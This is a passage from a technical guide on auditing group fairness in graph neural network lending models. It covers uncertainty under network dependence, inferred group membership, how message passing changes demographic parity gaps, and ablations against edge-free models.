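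The audit should therefore use the edges that will exist when the lender makes real decisions. *Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs* (2026) sets out a strict protocol for transductive models, which uses one fixed graph for message passing in training and evaluation and leaves out only the edges the model must predict. In inductive use, the graph at prediction time is larger than the training graph, so the auditor needs to record both graphs.

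*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) shows how much the training graph can affect fraud detection in Elliptic, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions over 49 time periods. For each of ten random seeds, Maganti trained the same model twice with the same settings, once with transactions from the later test periods in the training graph and once without them. The average F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 0.294 with those transactions and 0.689 without them. This drop is unusual because exposing a model to test data usually makes its results look better. Maganti did not measure fairness, but a model whose predictions change this much could easily have a different gap between groups.

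### Labels are scarce and selective

The auditor can compute ΔDP from every applicant the model scores, but can compute the gaps for equal opportunity and equalised odds only from people whose true labels are known. If the lender knows the outcomes for a random fifth of the 200 applicants, about 12 of the reliable people in group 1 and 6 in group 2 would have labels. With a measured true positive rate of 80% in both groups, the measured ΔEO would be zero, with a margin of error of about 39 percentage points.

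In practice the labelled people are rarely a random sample, because a lender usually learns whether someone repays only if it gave them a loan. If the current model approved all the known repayers, the measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups, whatever the real rates are. Labels from an older lending policy are more useful, but they describe the people that policy favoured. Predictive parity avoids most of this problem, since precision depends only on approved applicants.

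All of this applies to tabular models too, but on a graph the people with labels may also be concentrated in certain parts of it. A bank that has mostly lent in a few communities will mostly have labels there. Subramonian and colleagues found that people with more neighbours tend to be easier to classify, so if the labelled people are better connected, the measured error rates will be too low. One solution is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, which gives reliable labels but leads to some extra defaults.

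### How much could be chance

Suppose the 200 applicants are a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another, is

SE = √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With rates of 56% and 38% and 100 people in each group, this is 6.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 4 to 32 points. The data would be consistent with a trivial gap or a very large one.

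Singh and colleagues give formulas for choosing the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the lender would need about 230 people, slightly more than it has. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 760. A 10-point gap in true positive rates would take about 1,220, because only people who will repay count towards those rates. The best sample would draw 59% of its people from group 2, which has fewer repayers. In an income prediction model that Singh and colleagues tested, checking the true positive rate likewise took about 1.6 times as many people as checking demographic parity.

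Many audits skip this step and compare the gap with a fixed threshold such as 20 points. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that a fixed threshold treats a group of 10 people the same as a group of 10,000. They instead use a standard large-sample test when there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian estimate otherwise. The lender's smallest count is 38, so the large-sample test applies, and it gives the same interval of 4 to 32. Ferrara and colleagues also show that some groups are too small for any disadvantage to be statistically significant. If a model refuses 90% of people overall, this is true of any group with fewer than 35 members, even if the model refuses all of them.

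### Similar predictions among neighbours

These calculations assume that each applicant is a separate piece of evidence, which is not true of neighbours in a graph. The usual correction, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* describes for students taught in groups, multiplies the variance by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same cluster. Suppose the lender's applicants fall into clusters of 10, each entirely within one group, and the correlation in approvals is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so 100 people provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. The standard error rises from 6.9 to 11.6 points, and the interval now runs from about −5 to 41. The lender can no longer rule out a gap of zero or a small gap in the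 other direction.

Most correlations in educational studies lie between 0 and 0.20, so 0.2 is at the top of the usual range. In this example, however, any correlation above about 0.08 brings zero inside the interval.

The clusters matter this much because everyone in a cluster belongs to the same group. If each cluster had five people from each group, a community's good or bad luck would affect both approval rates equally and cancel out of the difference. The variance would be 20% smaller than the independent formula gives. High sensitive homophily therefore makes the gap harder to measure.

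An auditor can check for dependence between connected people's scores with Moran's I, which is roughly the average product of two neighbours' deviations from the mean, divided by the overall variance. For the five applicants, Moran's I is −0.19 when scores are based only on their own records, close to the −0.25 expected by chance in such a small graph. For the two-layer model's scores, it is 0.55. The applicants and their records are the same in both cases, so the extra similarity comes from message passing.

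Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, propose using Moran's I to measure dependence in social networks, with a test that shuffles the values among the nodes and recomputes the statistic. In their simulations of 200-person networks, the sample mean of a variable that spread between neighbours was unbiased, but the usual standard error, which ignores dependence, was too small. With the strongest dependence, it was 0.046, while the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.090.

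In a second simulation, which is closer to a fairness audit, Lee and Ogburn generated two unrelated variables that each spread through the same network and estimated the association between them. In an audit, the two variables would be group membership, which depends on the network because of sensitive homophily, and the prediction, which depends on it because of message passing. A 95% interval that ignored the network contained the true value, zero, 94.8% of the time when one variable was shuffled, but only 71.0% of the time when both depended strongly on the network. An auditor in the second case would report a spurious gap between groups about 29% of the time instead of 5%.

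Lee and Ogburn point out that such accidental associations tend to average out across many separate clusters. These associations may not average out in one large connected network, so the design effect of 2.8 could understate the problem and is best seen as a rough first correction.

### When an interval is needed

An auditor needs an interval only to draw conclusions about people or situations beyond those scored. If the lender scores every applicant in the one graph it cares about, ΔDP for those applicants is exactly 18 points. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) discusses the similar case of a researcher with data on all 50 US states. Researchers conventionally report standard errors as if the states were a random sample from a larger population, though it is hard to say what that population would be. An exact ΔEO would also require a true label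 for everyone in the graph.

If the auditor scores a random sample of nodes from that graph, the ordinary interval is appropriate, even if neighbours have very similar predictions. Once the model and the graph are fixed, each person's prediction is fixed too, so only the choice of sample is random. Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) that correlation within clusters is not in itself a reason to adjust. In one simulation, they drew a random 1% of a population of 10 million people in 100 clusters. Adjusting for clusters raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100, but the smaller figure was accurate.

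They recommend adjusting when the sample consists of clusters drawn from a larger set, or when whole clusters receive the same treatment. The first condition applies to a lender that audits its applicants in 20 communities and wants to know how the model would treat people in other communities, so the lender needs the wider interval of −5 to 41.

An auditor without access to the whole network may have to draw a sample by following links from person to person. Public health researchers use a version of this method, respondent-driven sampling, to reach hidden populations. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations on 85 known networks in which the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of a simple random sample, and the standard intervals were misleadingly narrow. At five times the variance, the lender's interval would run from about −12 to 48. *Network Structure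 and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (Verdery, Mouw and colleagues, 2015) shows that the usual variance estimates also rely on a strong assumption about the network, roughly that a recruit's characteristics depend only on those of the person who recruited them.

Claims about the future are the hardest to support. In Maganti's data, the share of fraudulent transactions fell from 11.6% to 0.3% after a certain point in the test period, and no interval calculated from the earlier data would have allowed for that drop. An interval for one model is also not enough to support claims about whether the data would lead to unfair decisions regardless of which model a lender trained on it. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) found in simulations that intervals for a fixed model, when used this way, can contain the true value far less often than they should.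 Retraining the model on the same graph adds further variation.

### What existing fairness tests cover

Most tests for fairness gaps assume that records are independent. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) uses this assumption to derive an interval for the ratio of approval rates, and Ferrara and colleagues also make it. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) criticises audits for reporting single figures without uncertainty and for treating people as isolated, but addresses these problems in separate chapters.

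*Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives a test of predictive parity that allows for dependence between records from the same person but assumes that different people are independent. The test would work if Ana applied for three loans, but it would not account for her connection to Ben.

*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a solution for graphs. Its method gives each person a set of plausible labels that contains the true label with a given probability. It then limits how much groups can differ in, for example, how often "will repay" appears in people's sets. The guarantee requires exchangeability rather than independence. Exchangeability means that the labelled nodes used to set the cut-off and the nodes to be predicted could swap places without changing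 the probabilities. This holds for a transductive graph model if the labelled nodes are a random selection, but not if they are only the people a lender approved. The method controls gaps between prediction sets, so it does not provide an interval for ΔDP.

Statistical work outside the fairness literature may fill this gap. In a regression of the approval decision on group membership, the coefficient is the difference in approval rates. *Least Squares Inference for Data with Network Dependency* (2024) develops standard errors for such coefficients that allow for network dependence without strong assumptions about its form. An auditor could use these standard errors for ΔDP, though the lender would still need to check that they are reliable for its own network.

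### When the groups are unknown

Auditors often do not know who belongs to which group. US consumer finance rules expect creditors to be fair without asking applicants about characteristics such as race, religion or sex (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *fair GNN-WOD*, 2025). Where companies can ask, fewer than 30% of users disclose such information voluntarily, according to research cited in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

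Measuring only survey respondents can hide almost all of a gap. Suppose the lender surveys its applicants after its decisions, and refused applicants in group 2 are less willing to reply than approved ones. If 15 of the group's 38 approved members and 12 of its 62 refused members respond, the approval rate among respondents is 15/27, or 56%. If the respondents in group 1 are representative, their rate is also 56%, so the measured ΔDP is almost zero instead of 18 points.

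The alternative is to infer people's groups from other data. Errors in the inferred groups make the gap look smaller if they are unrelated to the model's decisions. For example, if the true approval rates are 56% and 38%, and 10% of the people assigned to each group really belong to the other, the measured rates are 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × 38 = 54.2% and 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 56 = 39.8%. The measured gap is then 14.4 points instead of 18. In general, an error rate of e in both groups multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e, so an auditor who knows e can correct for it.

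On a graph, errors in inferring people's groups are probably related to the model's decisions, because the obvious way to infer someone's group is from their contacts, and the model uses the same contacts to make its prediction. Suppose that ten members of group 2 mostly have contacts in group 1. They are wrongly assigned to group 1, and the model approves nine of them because of their contacts' good records. Ten members of group 1 mostly have contacts in group 2, so they are wrongly assigned to group 2, and the model approves only one of them. The measured approval rates are then 64% and 30%. The error rate is still 10%, as before, but the measured gap is 34 points, almost twice the true gap of 18.

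Recent methods for reducing unfairness with limited group data try to deal with these errors. Wang, Yin and colleagues train a graph model on the people who disclosed their group, use it to infer everyone else's, and give less weight to people whose inferred group is uncertain. This reduces the harm from wrong guesses, but on a graph with high sensitive homophily, the people given the least weight are probably those with contacts in both groups. The method's proven upper limit on ΔDP applies to the difference in average scores. If everyone in group 1 scored 0.51 and everyone in group 2 scored 0.49, the averages would differ by only 2 points, but a cut-off of 0.5 would produce a ΔDP of 100.

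Wang, Liu and colleagues' method does not need any disclosed groups. They warn that a model trained to reduce a gap between inferred groups could do so by changing the groups. If ten refused members of group 2 were reassigned to group 1, the measured gap would fall from 18 points to 9 without any change in the decisions. Their method also tries to make the inferred groups independent of the true labels, so that it does not infer someone's race from, say, whether they repaid a loan. But if the real groups have different base rates, as in the lender's example, inferred groups that are independent of repayment cannot match them.

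*Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's gradients instead of inferring groups. These gradients show how each person's error would change the model during training. In seven synthetic datasets, the difference between the groups' average gradients among misclassified people had a correlation of 0.93 with ΔDP. Calculating that difference requires knowing the groups, so *Grad2Fair* proposes a substitute, GradDist, which is the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of misclassified people's gradients.

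GradDist may be useful as a warning sign, but it does not measure a group fairness gap. The two peaks could reflect a different division, such as between people the model wrongly approved and people it wrongly refused. The peaks can also fail to separate even when the groups differ. On a sample from the social network Pokec, the two groups' gradients overlapped completely, so a low GradDist there would not be evidence that the model treats the groups equally.

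## How message passing changes the gap

A tabular model and a graph model can have very different fairness gaps on the same records because message passing mixes each person's data with that of their contacts. This averaging usually brings the data of two groups closer together, which reduces the gap. But it also reduces the variation within each group, which makes the groups easier to tell apart and can widen the gap. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on what share of people's contacts belong to their own group.

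### Averaging one feature

Suppose the lender's only feature is how far each applicant's savings are above or below the typical level, in months of income. The two groups are the same size. The feature is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 2, but its mean is +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 2. A tabular model that approves everyone above 0 approves 69% of group 1 and 31% of group 2, so ΔDP is 38 percentage points.

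Suppose the lender replaces each applicant's savings with the average savings of ten contacts. Each contact is an independent random draw from the applicant's own group with probability h and from the other group otherwise. For a member of group 1, the expected average is h × 1 + (1 − h) × (−1) = 2h − 1. For a member of group 2, it is −(2h − 1). The difference between the group means therefore falls from 2 to 2(2h − 1).

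The spread falls too. Contacts' savings vary because people within a group differ, which contributes 4 to the variance, and because contacts come from different groups, which contributes 4h(1 − h). Averaging ten independent contacts divides the total by ten, so

standard deviation = √((4 + 4h(1 − h)) / 10)

ΔDP ≈ 2Φ((2h − 1) / standard deviation) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

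| Data used | Difference in means | Standard deviation | ΔDP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own savings | 2.0 | 2.00 | 38 |
| Ten contacts, h = 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.66 | 77 |
| Ten contacts, h = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 22 |

At h = 0.9, the difference in means falls by a fifth but the spread falls by two thirds, so the gap doubles. At about h = 0.67, the two effects cancel out and the gap stays the same. At h = 0.6, the difference in means almost disappears and the gap shrinks. At h = 0.5, both groups have the same mix of contacts, so ΔDP is zero.

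Real networks break several of the assumptions in this example. For example, a GCN includes the applicant's own record in the average, which keeps the group means further apart. With ten contacts plus the applicant, ΔDP is 81 points at h = 0.9 and 32 points at h = 0.6, and the break-even share falls to 0.63.

A person's contacts are also not independent draws, since people with savings tend to know others with savings, even within one group. If the correlation between their savings is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, as in the earlier example of clustered applicants. The averages then vary more, which lowers ΔDP at h = 0.9 from 77 points to 54 and raises the break-even share to 0.77.

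The effect of averaging also depends on the cut-off, and is largest when the cut-off is midway between the groups, as in the example. If the lender approved only people above 1, ΔDP would be 34 points using each person's own savings and 38 points using the average at h = 0.9.

### More contacts and more layers

The difference in means stays the same however many contacts people have, but the spread falls as they have more. A given share of same-group contacts therefore produces a larger gap in a denser network. The table shows ΔDP in points, with applicants' own records left out of the average.

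| Share of contacts from own group (h) | 5 contacts | 10 contacts | 40 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 22 | 43 |
| 0.75 | 39 | 53 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 61 | 77 | 98 |
| Break-even share | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

If each person has 40 contacts and 60% of them belong to the person's own group, the gap is already slightly larger than in the tabular model.

A second layer averages the contacts' averages, so it includes contacts of contacts. Someone two steps away belongs to the applicant's own group with probability h² + (1 − h)², because either both steps stay within a group or both cross between groups. That probability is 0.82 at h = 0.9 and 0.52 at h = 0.6. If every applicant reaches 100 different people in two steps, the second layer raises ΔDP from 77 to 98 points at h = 0.9 and lowers it from 22 to 14 at h = 0.6. In real networks, contacts of contacts overlap, so a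 second layer adds fewer new records and has a smaller effect.

*FairSample* (2024) gives a general version of this calculation for GCNs without the nonlinear step. For a GCN with K layers, the limit it derives for the gap between the groups' scores depends on how likely a walk along K randomly chosen edges is to end in each group, given the group where it starts.

Sensitive homophily is therefore only part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues argue that an edge between two members of the same group may carry information about the group, but that its effect on predictions also depends on whether its position lets repeated message passing spread that information widely. They look for such positions around hubs and triangles, without assuming that every hub or triangle is a problem.

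### A condition for amplification

Jiang and colleagues derived a condition for message passing to make groups easier to distinguish. They consider a random graph in which the chance of an edge depends only on whether two nodes belong to the same group. The features are normally distributed, with a different mean in each group but the same covariance. According to their theorem, one layer of GCN-style averaging amplifies bias if

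(ν₁ − ν₂)² × min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1.

- ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the expected numbers of nodes in the average for a member of group 1 and a member of group 2, counting the node itself.
- ν₁ is the share of group 1 in the average for a member of group 1.
- ν₂ is the share of group 1 in the average for a member of group 2.

The difference between the group means shrinks by a factor of ν₁ − ν₂, and the variance shrinks by a factor of ζ. The condition therefore holds when the variance shrinks more than the squared difference in means does. If each average covers ten nodes and a share h of them come from the node's own group, then ν₁ = h, ν₂ = 1 − h, and the condition becomes 10(2h − 1)² > 1, or h > 0.66. This is close to the break-even share of 0.67 in the savings example.

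Jiang and colleagues use "bias" to mean an upper bound on the mutual information between the features and the group, which is how much the features reveal about group membership. This differs from ΔDP, although both increase in the savings example at high h. The condition is also meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so a graph that fails it could still widen the gap.

The result also depends on group sizes. Suppose people have ten contacts on average and 90% of edges join members of the same group. The left-hand side of the condition is 7.4 if the groups are equal in size, well above 1, but only 0.4 if group 2 has 10% of the people. In the unequal population, 82% of random edges would join members of the same group, so 90% is only slightly above chance. Members of group 2 would have about five contacts in group 1 and only one in their own group, so averaging would make them look much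 more like group 1.

Jiang and colleagues also measured the change in ΔDP in simulated graphs, many with 10,000 nodes and about ten neighbours per node. Message passing generally increased ΔDP more when sensitive homophily was higher. The increase was also larger when graphs were bigger or denser, or when their groups were closer in size, as the theorem predicts.

However, the proof accounts for differences between people within a group but omits variation in which groups a person's neighbours come from. In the savings example, the omission only moves the break-even share from 0.67 to 0.66. It matters more when the groups are already far apart. If the standard deviation of savings is 0.5 instead of 2, averaging ten contacts at h = 0.7 reduces ΔDP from 95 points to 77. The left-hand side of the condition is 1.6, so the theorem wrongly predicts that the groups will become easier to distinguish.

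Jiang, Han and colleagues later wrote in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) that aggregation amplifies bias compared with an MLP, without mentioning a minimum level of homophily. The savings example at h = 0.6 shows that aggregation does not always amplify bias.

*BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measures bias by how tightly each group's members cluster around the group's centre, so tighter clusters count as more bias. It proves that message passing tightens these clusters, and that they tighten faster when nodes have more neighbours. The proof uses a GCN without the nonlinear step, assumes that edges form independently of group, and treats the group centres as fixed. The last assumption is a problem because the centres usually move closer together. In the savings example at h = 0.5, the variance within each group falls from 4 to 0.5, so bias on this measure rises eightfold, but both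 groups have the same mean and ΔDP is zero. The paper's own remedy relies on the centres moving. *BeMap* shows that they coincide if every node's neighbourhood has the same mix of groups, and it samples neighbours to get close to this.

### Average scores and actual decisions

*FairProp* limits the fairness gap using a model's final representations, the lists of numbers that its last layer turns into predictions. For a model with two outcomes, the limit is

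gap in average scores ≤ (1 / 2√2) × (‖W‖ × δ + 2 × max √tr(W C Wᵀ)).

Here δ is the largest distance between the mean representations of any two groups. W is the last layer's weight matrix, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. C is the covariance of the representations within a group, so tr(W C Wᵀ) measures how much the last layer's outputs vary within that group. The formula uses the group with the most variation.

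With one feature and a standard logistic score, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the limit is a quarter of the difference in means plus half the standard deviation. The table applies this limit to the savings example, with all gaps in points.

| Data used | Limit on the gap in average scores | Actual gap in average scores | ΔDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own savings | 150 | 30 | 38 |
| Ten contacts, h = 0.9 | 73 | 35 | 77 |
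| Ten contacts, h = 0.6 | 45 | 9 | 22 |

No gap can exceed 100 points, so the first limit provides no information. At h = 0.9 the limit is half as large but ΔDP is twice as large. A lender that saw only the limit might conclude that averaging had made the model fairer.

Average scores can mislead too, as in the earlier example of groups that scored 0.51 and 0.49. Averaging over contacts moves everyone's score closer to 0.5, so at h = 0.9 the gap in average scores rises only from 30 to 35 points while ΔDP doubles. *FairProp* explains that the gap in average scores equals the gap in decisions only if decisions are random, with a score of 0.7 giving a 70% chance of approval. Lenders normally use a fixed cut-off instead.

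The limit includes the spread within groups because groups with equal means can still have different approval rates. Suppose savings are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. A tabular model then approves both groups at the same rate, whatever its cut-off. A graph model instead averages savings over each person's contacts, and members of group 1 have 16 contacts each while members of group 2 have four. These averages have a standard deviation of 2/√16 = 0.5 in group 1 and 2/√4 = 1.0 in group 2. If the lender approves people whose average is above 0.5, it approves 16% of group 1 and 31% of group 2.

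Message passing has created a ΔDP of 15 points between groups with identical savings, only because one group has more contacts. The gap is the same whether or not the contacts belong to the same group. With logistic scores centred on the cut-off, the groups' average scores would differ by only about 1 point. If the cut-off were −0.5, the lender would approve 84% of group 1 and 69% of group 2, so the less connected group would be worse off instead.

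The experiments in *FairProp* show the same problem on a smaller scale. Its method forces the groups to have exactly the same mean representation after every message-passing step. The remaining ΔDP was between 0.2 and 0.7 points on three datasets but 3.5 points on a fourth, Recidivism. Equal means are enough when a model with a linear last layer predicts a number, such as the expected loss on a loan. In that case the limit on the gap has no term for the spread, and the difference between the groups' average predictions was exactly zero on all three datasets tested.

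*Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier limit for two layers of its own fair message-passing method. This limit uses the largest deviation of any person's features from the overall mean, multiplied by about ten when the groups are large, instead of the spread within groups. One very unusual applicant can therefore make it useless. Zhu and colleagues also describe minimising the distance between the mean representations as equivalent to minimising ΔDP, which they define with average predicted probabilities. This equivalence does not hold for decisions. In the example with 16 and four contacts, the distance is zero but the gap in approval rates is 15 points.

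### Why deleting the sensitive attribute protects less

A tabular model can still pick up information about a sensitive attribute after the attribute is deleted, because other features in a person's record may be correlated with their group. In a graph, contacts' records add more information. Someone guessing an applicant's group would be right 69% of the time using the applicant's own savings in the first example, and 89% of the time using the average savings of ten contacts at h = 0.9.

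The difference is clearer for rare features. Suppose 10% of group 2 use a money-transfer service and nobody in group 1 does. In a tabular model, this feature identifies one in ten members of group 2. Message passing also gives the model information about each person's contacts. If each person has ten contacts and h = 0.9, 61% of group 2 have at least one contact who uses the service, compared with 10% of group 1.

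A feature that seems harmless in a table can therefore become a strong clue to group membership after message passing. Suppose a feature has a mean of +0.1 in group 1 and −0.1 in group 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Its correlation with group membership is 0.10, which few auditors would worry about. After averaging over 40 contacts at h = 0.95, the correlation rises to 0.49.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, found that message passing on the German credit dataset made some features that were initially unrelated to the sensitive attribute highly correlated with it. Hiding only the sensitive attribute did not eliminate the gap. Hiding the four features most correlated with the attribute, including the attribute itself, reduced a GCN's ΔDP from 35.2 points to 11.4. When they chose the four features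 by their correlations after message passing instead, ΔDP fell to 8.3 points.

Message passing may not explain all of the second improvement. The same change of features reduced ΔDP from 8.3 to 6.6 points for an MLP, which does not use the edges. In Credit, another dataset, correlations changed little after message passing, and both ways of choosing features gave identical results for the GCN and barely reduced the gap.

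Lin and colleagues tested directly whether a graph model's representations reveal the sensitive attribute. They used Pokec-z, one of the two Pokec samples, with users' region as the sensitive attribute. They trained a two-layer MLP and a two-layer GCN without this attribute, froze the first layer of each, and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict each user's region from that layer's output.

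The classifier assigned every user to the larger group when it used the MLP's output, even users in the smaller group whose neighbours were all in it too. With the GCN's output, it was much more accurate for users whose neighbours were mostly in the smaller group. The models' designs differed only in message passing, so the extra information came from the edges.

The MLP's output may still have contained information about region that was too weak to justify guessing anything but the larger group in the test. Pokec-z is also an extreme case, with a sensitive homophily of about 95%. A model whose representations reveal the group does not necessarily have a large gap, though training encourages it to use that information if the groups have different base rates.

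Features may matter more than edges to this kind of leakage. *MAPPING* (2024) studies what happens when an organisation releases network data without the sensitive attribute. Attackers who knew the attribute for only a few people could infer it for the rest. The leak was largest when both the features and the edges were biased. When the features had little bias, edge bias made little difference. This fits the savings example, in which averaging cannot separate group means that start out equal. Homophily is therefore less of a risk for a lender that has removed every feature related to group, although differences in the number of contacts can still create a gap.

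### When the graph changes

The model in the savings example averages the savings of a person's ten contacts and approves anyone whose average is above 0. A lender might audit this model in a city where h is 0.6, find a ΔDP of 22 points, and then use it in a city where h is 0.9, where ΔDP would be 77 points. A tabular model would have a gap of 38 points in both cities, because each group's savings have the same distribution in both.

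Low sensitive homophily can be just as harmful. If edges represent payments and most payments are between shop owners from one group and customers from the other, h might be 0.1. The model would then approve 11% of group 1 and 89% of group 2. ΔDP would again be 77 points, but now group 1 would be worse off. ΔDP is an absolute difference, so a lender needs to look at the approval rates to notice the reversal.

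*Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that treats high and low homophily alike. For each node, it takes the absolute difference between the shares of the neighbourhood, including the node itself, that belong to the node's own group and to the other group. The average over all nodes is u, which corresponds to |2h − 1| in the savings example. It is 0.8 at both h = 0.9 and h = 0.1, and 0 when every neighbourhood is evenly mixed.

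Their theoretical argument has two steps. First, they show that, among people with the same true label, the distance between different groups' averaged features grows with u and with the original difference between the group means. Second, they show that the equalised odds gap is at most this distance times a constant, which depends on how sharply the model's output can change with its input. They define the gap as the average of the differences in true positive and true negative rates, so their figures are not comparable with figures that use the larger of the two differences.

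The first step leaves the spread of the features at its original size, however many neighbours are averaged. It therefore explains why less balanced neighbourhoods lead to larger gaps, but not why a graph model can have a larger gap than a tabular one. In the savings example, the graph model's gap is larger because the spread is smaller.

Li and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much the gap can grow when a lender applies a model to a new graph. They divide people into four categories by group and true label, then match each person in the new graph to the person in the same category of the training graph whose model representation is most similar. The gap grows by at most a constant times the sum, over the four categories, of the largest distance between a person and their match.

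The gap can't grow much if everyone in the new graph has a close match, but one person without a close match makes the limit loose, even if the model treats everyone else as before. The proof also assumes that predictions change smoothly as representations change, so it applies to scores rather than to decisions made with a cut-off. Li and colleagues say they were looking for conditions that would ensure fairness on the new graph, not for a tight limit.

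To test this, they divided Bail, a network of defendants released on bail, into communities. They trained models on one community and tested them on four others, with race as the sensitive attribute. The table gives the average gaps in points over five runs.

| Test community | GCN, ΔDP | MLP, ΔDP | GCN, equalised odds | MLP, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| B2 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
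| B3 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| B4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 3.3 |

The GCN's ΔDP was almost three times as large on B3 as on B4. The MLP's ΔDP also varied, so the edges cannot be the only cause, and the communities probably differ in their members' features. The results were also noisy. For the MLP on B1, the standard deviation of ΔDP across runs was 9.4 points, about twice the average. The GCN still had a larger equalised odds gap than the MLP in all four communities.

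Methods designed to reduce unfairness did not always help on a new graph. Wang, Zhao and colleagues' FairVGNN had a ΔDP of 11.1 points on B1, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary GCN. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains on artificial graphs with unbalanced neighbourhoods, had the smallest equalised odds gap in every community.

A second experiment gives better evidence about edges, because Li and colleagues changed only the edges of B1 and B2. Most models had their smallest equalised odds gap when neighbourhoods were evenly mixed. The gap grew as u increased, whether the extra neighbours came from a person's own group or the other one. The baseline models also tended to become more accurate as the share of same-group neighbours rose, because people in the same group often had the same label. A lender that chose between networks on accuracy alone could therefore end up with a larger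 gap.

Accuracy can also fall so far that the gap means little. When Li and colleagues trained a GCN on Pokec-z and tested it on Pokec-n, a sample from other provinces, it had an accuracy of 54.8% and a ΔDP of 7.4 points. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested a GCN on Pokec-n itself and got 73.1% and 3.5 points, though with a different experimental setup. Li and colleagues note that a model that misclassifies everyone has an equalised odds gap of zero.

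Graph models can lose information that travels through many layers or a few crowded connections, so developers sometimes rewire the graph, adding or removing edges to improve accuracy. According to *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring*, the standard rewiring methods improve accuracy but reinforce existing biases in the network and reduce fairness. A lender that rewires its graph should therefore repeat the fairness audit, as it would after moving to a new city.

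## Testing whether the graph causes the gap

A lender can find out how much of its graph model's fairness gap comes from the graph by training a second model without the edges. If the gap barely changes, the cause lies in people's own records or in the labels. The closest equivalent for a tabular model is to remove a column and retrain.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Split people into training, validation and test sets, and use the same split for every model.
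2. Train a GCN on the features and the edges.
3. Train an MLP of the same size on the features alone.
4. Train a third model on the edges alone.
5. Choose each model's checkpoint, a copy saved at one point in training, by the same rule.
6. Repeat with several random seeds, which set the models' starting weights, and compare accuracy, ΔDP and ΔEO.

The simplest way to make the MLP the same size as the GCN is to keep the GCN and connect each node only to itself. Each average then covers only the person's own record, while the number of weights stays the same. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Devil is in the Data*. Jiang and colleagues instead gave every model two layers of 64 units and 300 rounds of training. Matching sizes isolates the effect of the edges, but a lender that gave up the graph would tune its tabular model separately, so a tuned MLP is worth testing too.

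The edges-only model is harder to design. Zhu and colleagues set every node's features to 1. A plain average would then give everyone 1, and the model would learn nothing. The GCN's scaling instead gives the five applicants from the first example 0.96 (Ana and Ben), 1.12 (Chloe), 1.03 (David) and 0.91 (Eva). These values depend only on how many contacts people and their neighbours have, so the model can't learn which community someone belongs to.

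In *Say No to the Discrimination*, Dai and Wang (2020) added the output of DeepWalk to an MLP's features. DeepWalk follows random paths through a network and gives similar lists of numbers to nodes that often appear close together on those paths. A lender could also train a model on these lists alone.

### Reading the result

If the GCN is more accurate than the MLP but has a larger gap, the lender faces a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. If the gap grows and accuracy does not, the lender should drop the edges. If neither changes, the MLP is the better choice because it is simpler. The gap can also shrink, because averaging over a mixed neighbourhood brings the groups closer together.

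A larger ΔDP alone does not show that the graph disadvantages a group. Suppose the MLP performs like the earlier model for 200 applicants, with true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% in both groups and a ΔDP of 18 points. If adding the edges improves these rates to 90% and 10%, ΔDP rises to 24 points while the equalised odds gap stays at zero. It therefore helps to compare ΔDP with the difference in base rates, which is the ΔDP of a perfect classifier.

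The edges-only model shows whether people's positions in the network alone can produce a gap. Sometimes the features and the edges each produce little gap separately but a larger one together. Lee, Shin and Kim (2025) call this "potential bias" in *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing*. Because of this, the lender cannot add up the gaps of the two partial models and attribute a percentage to each.

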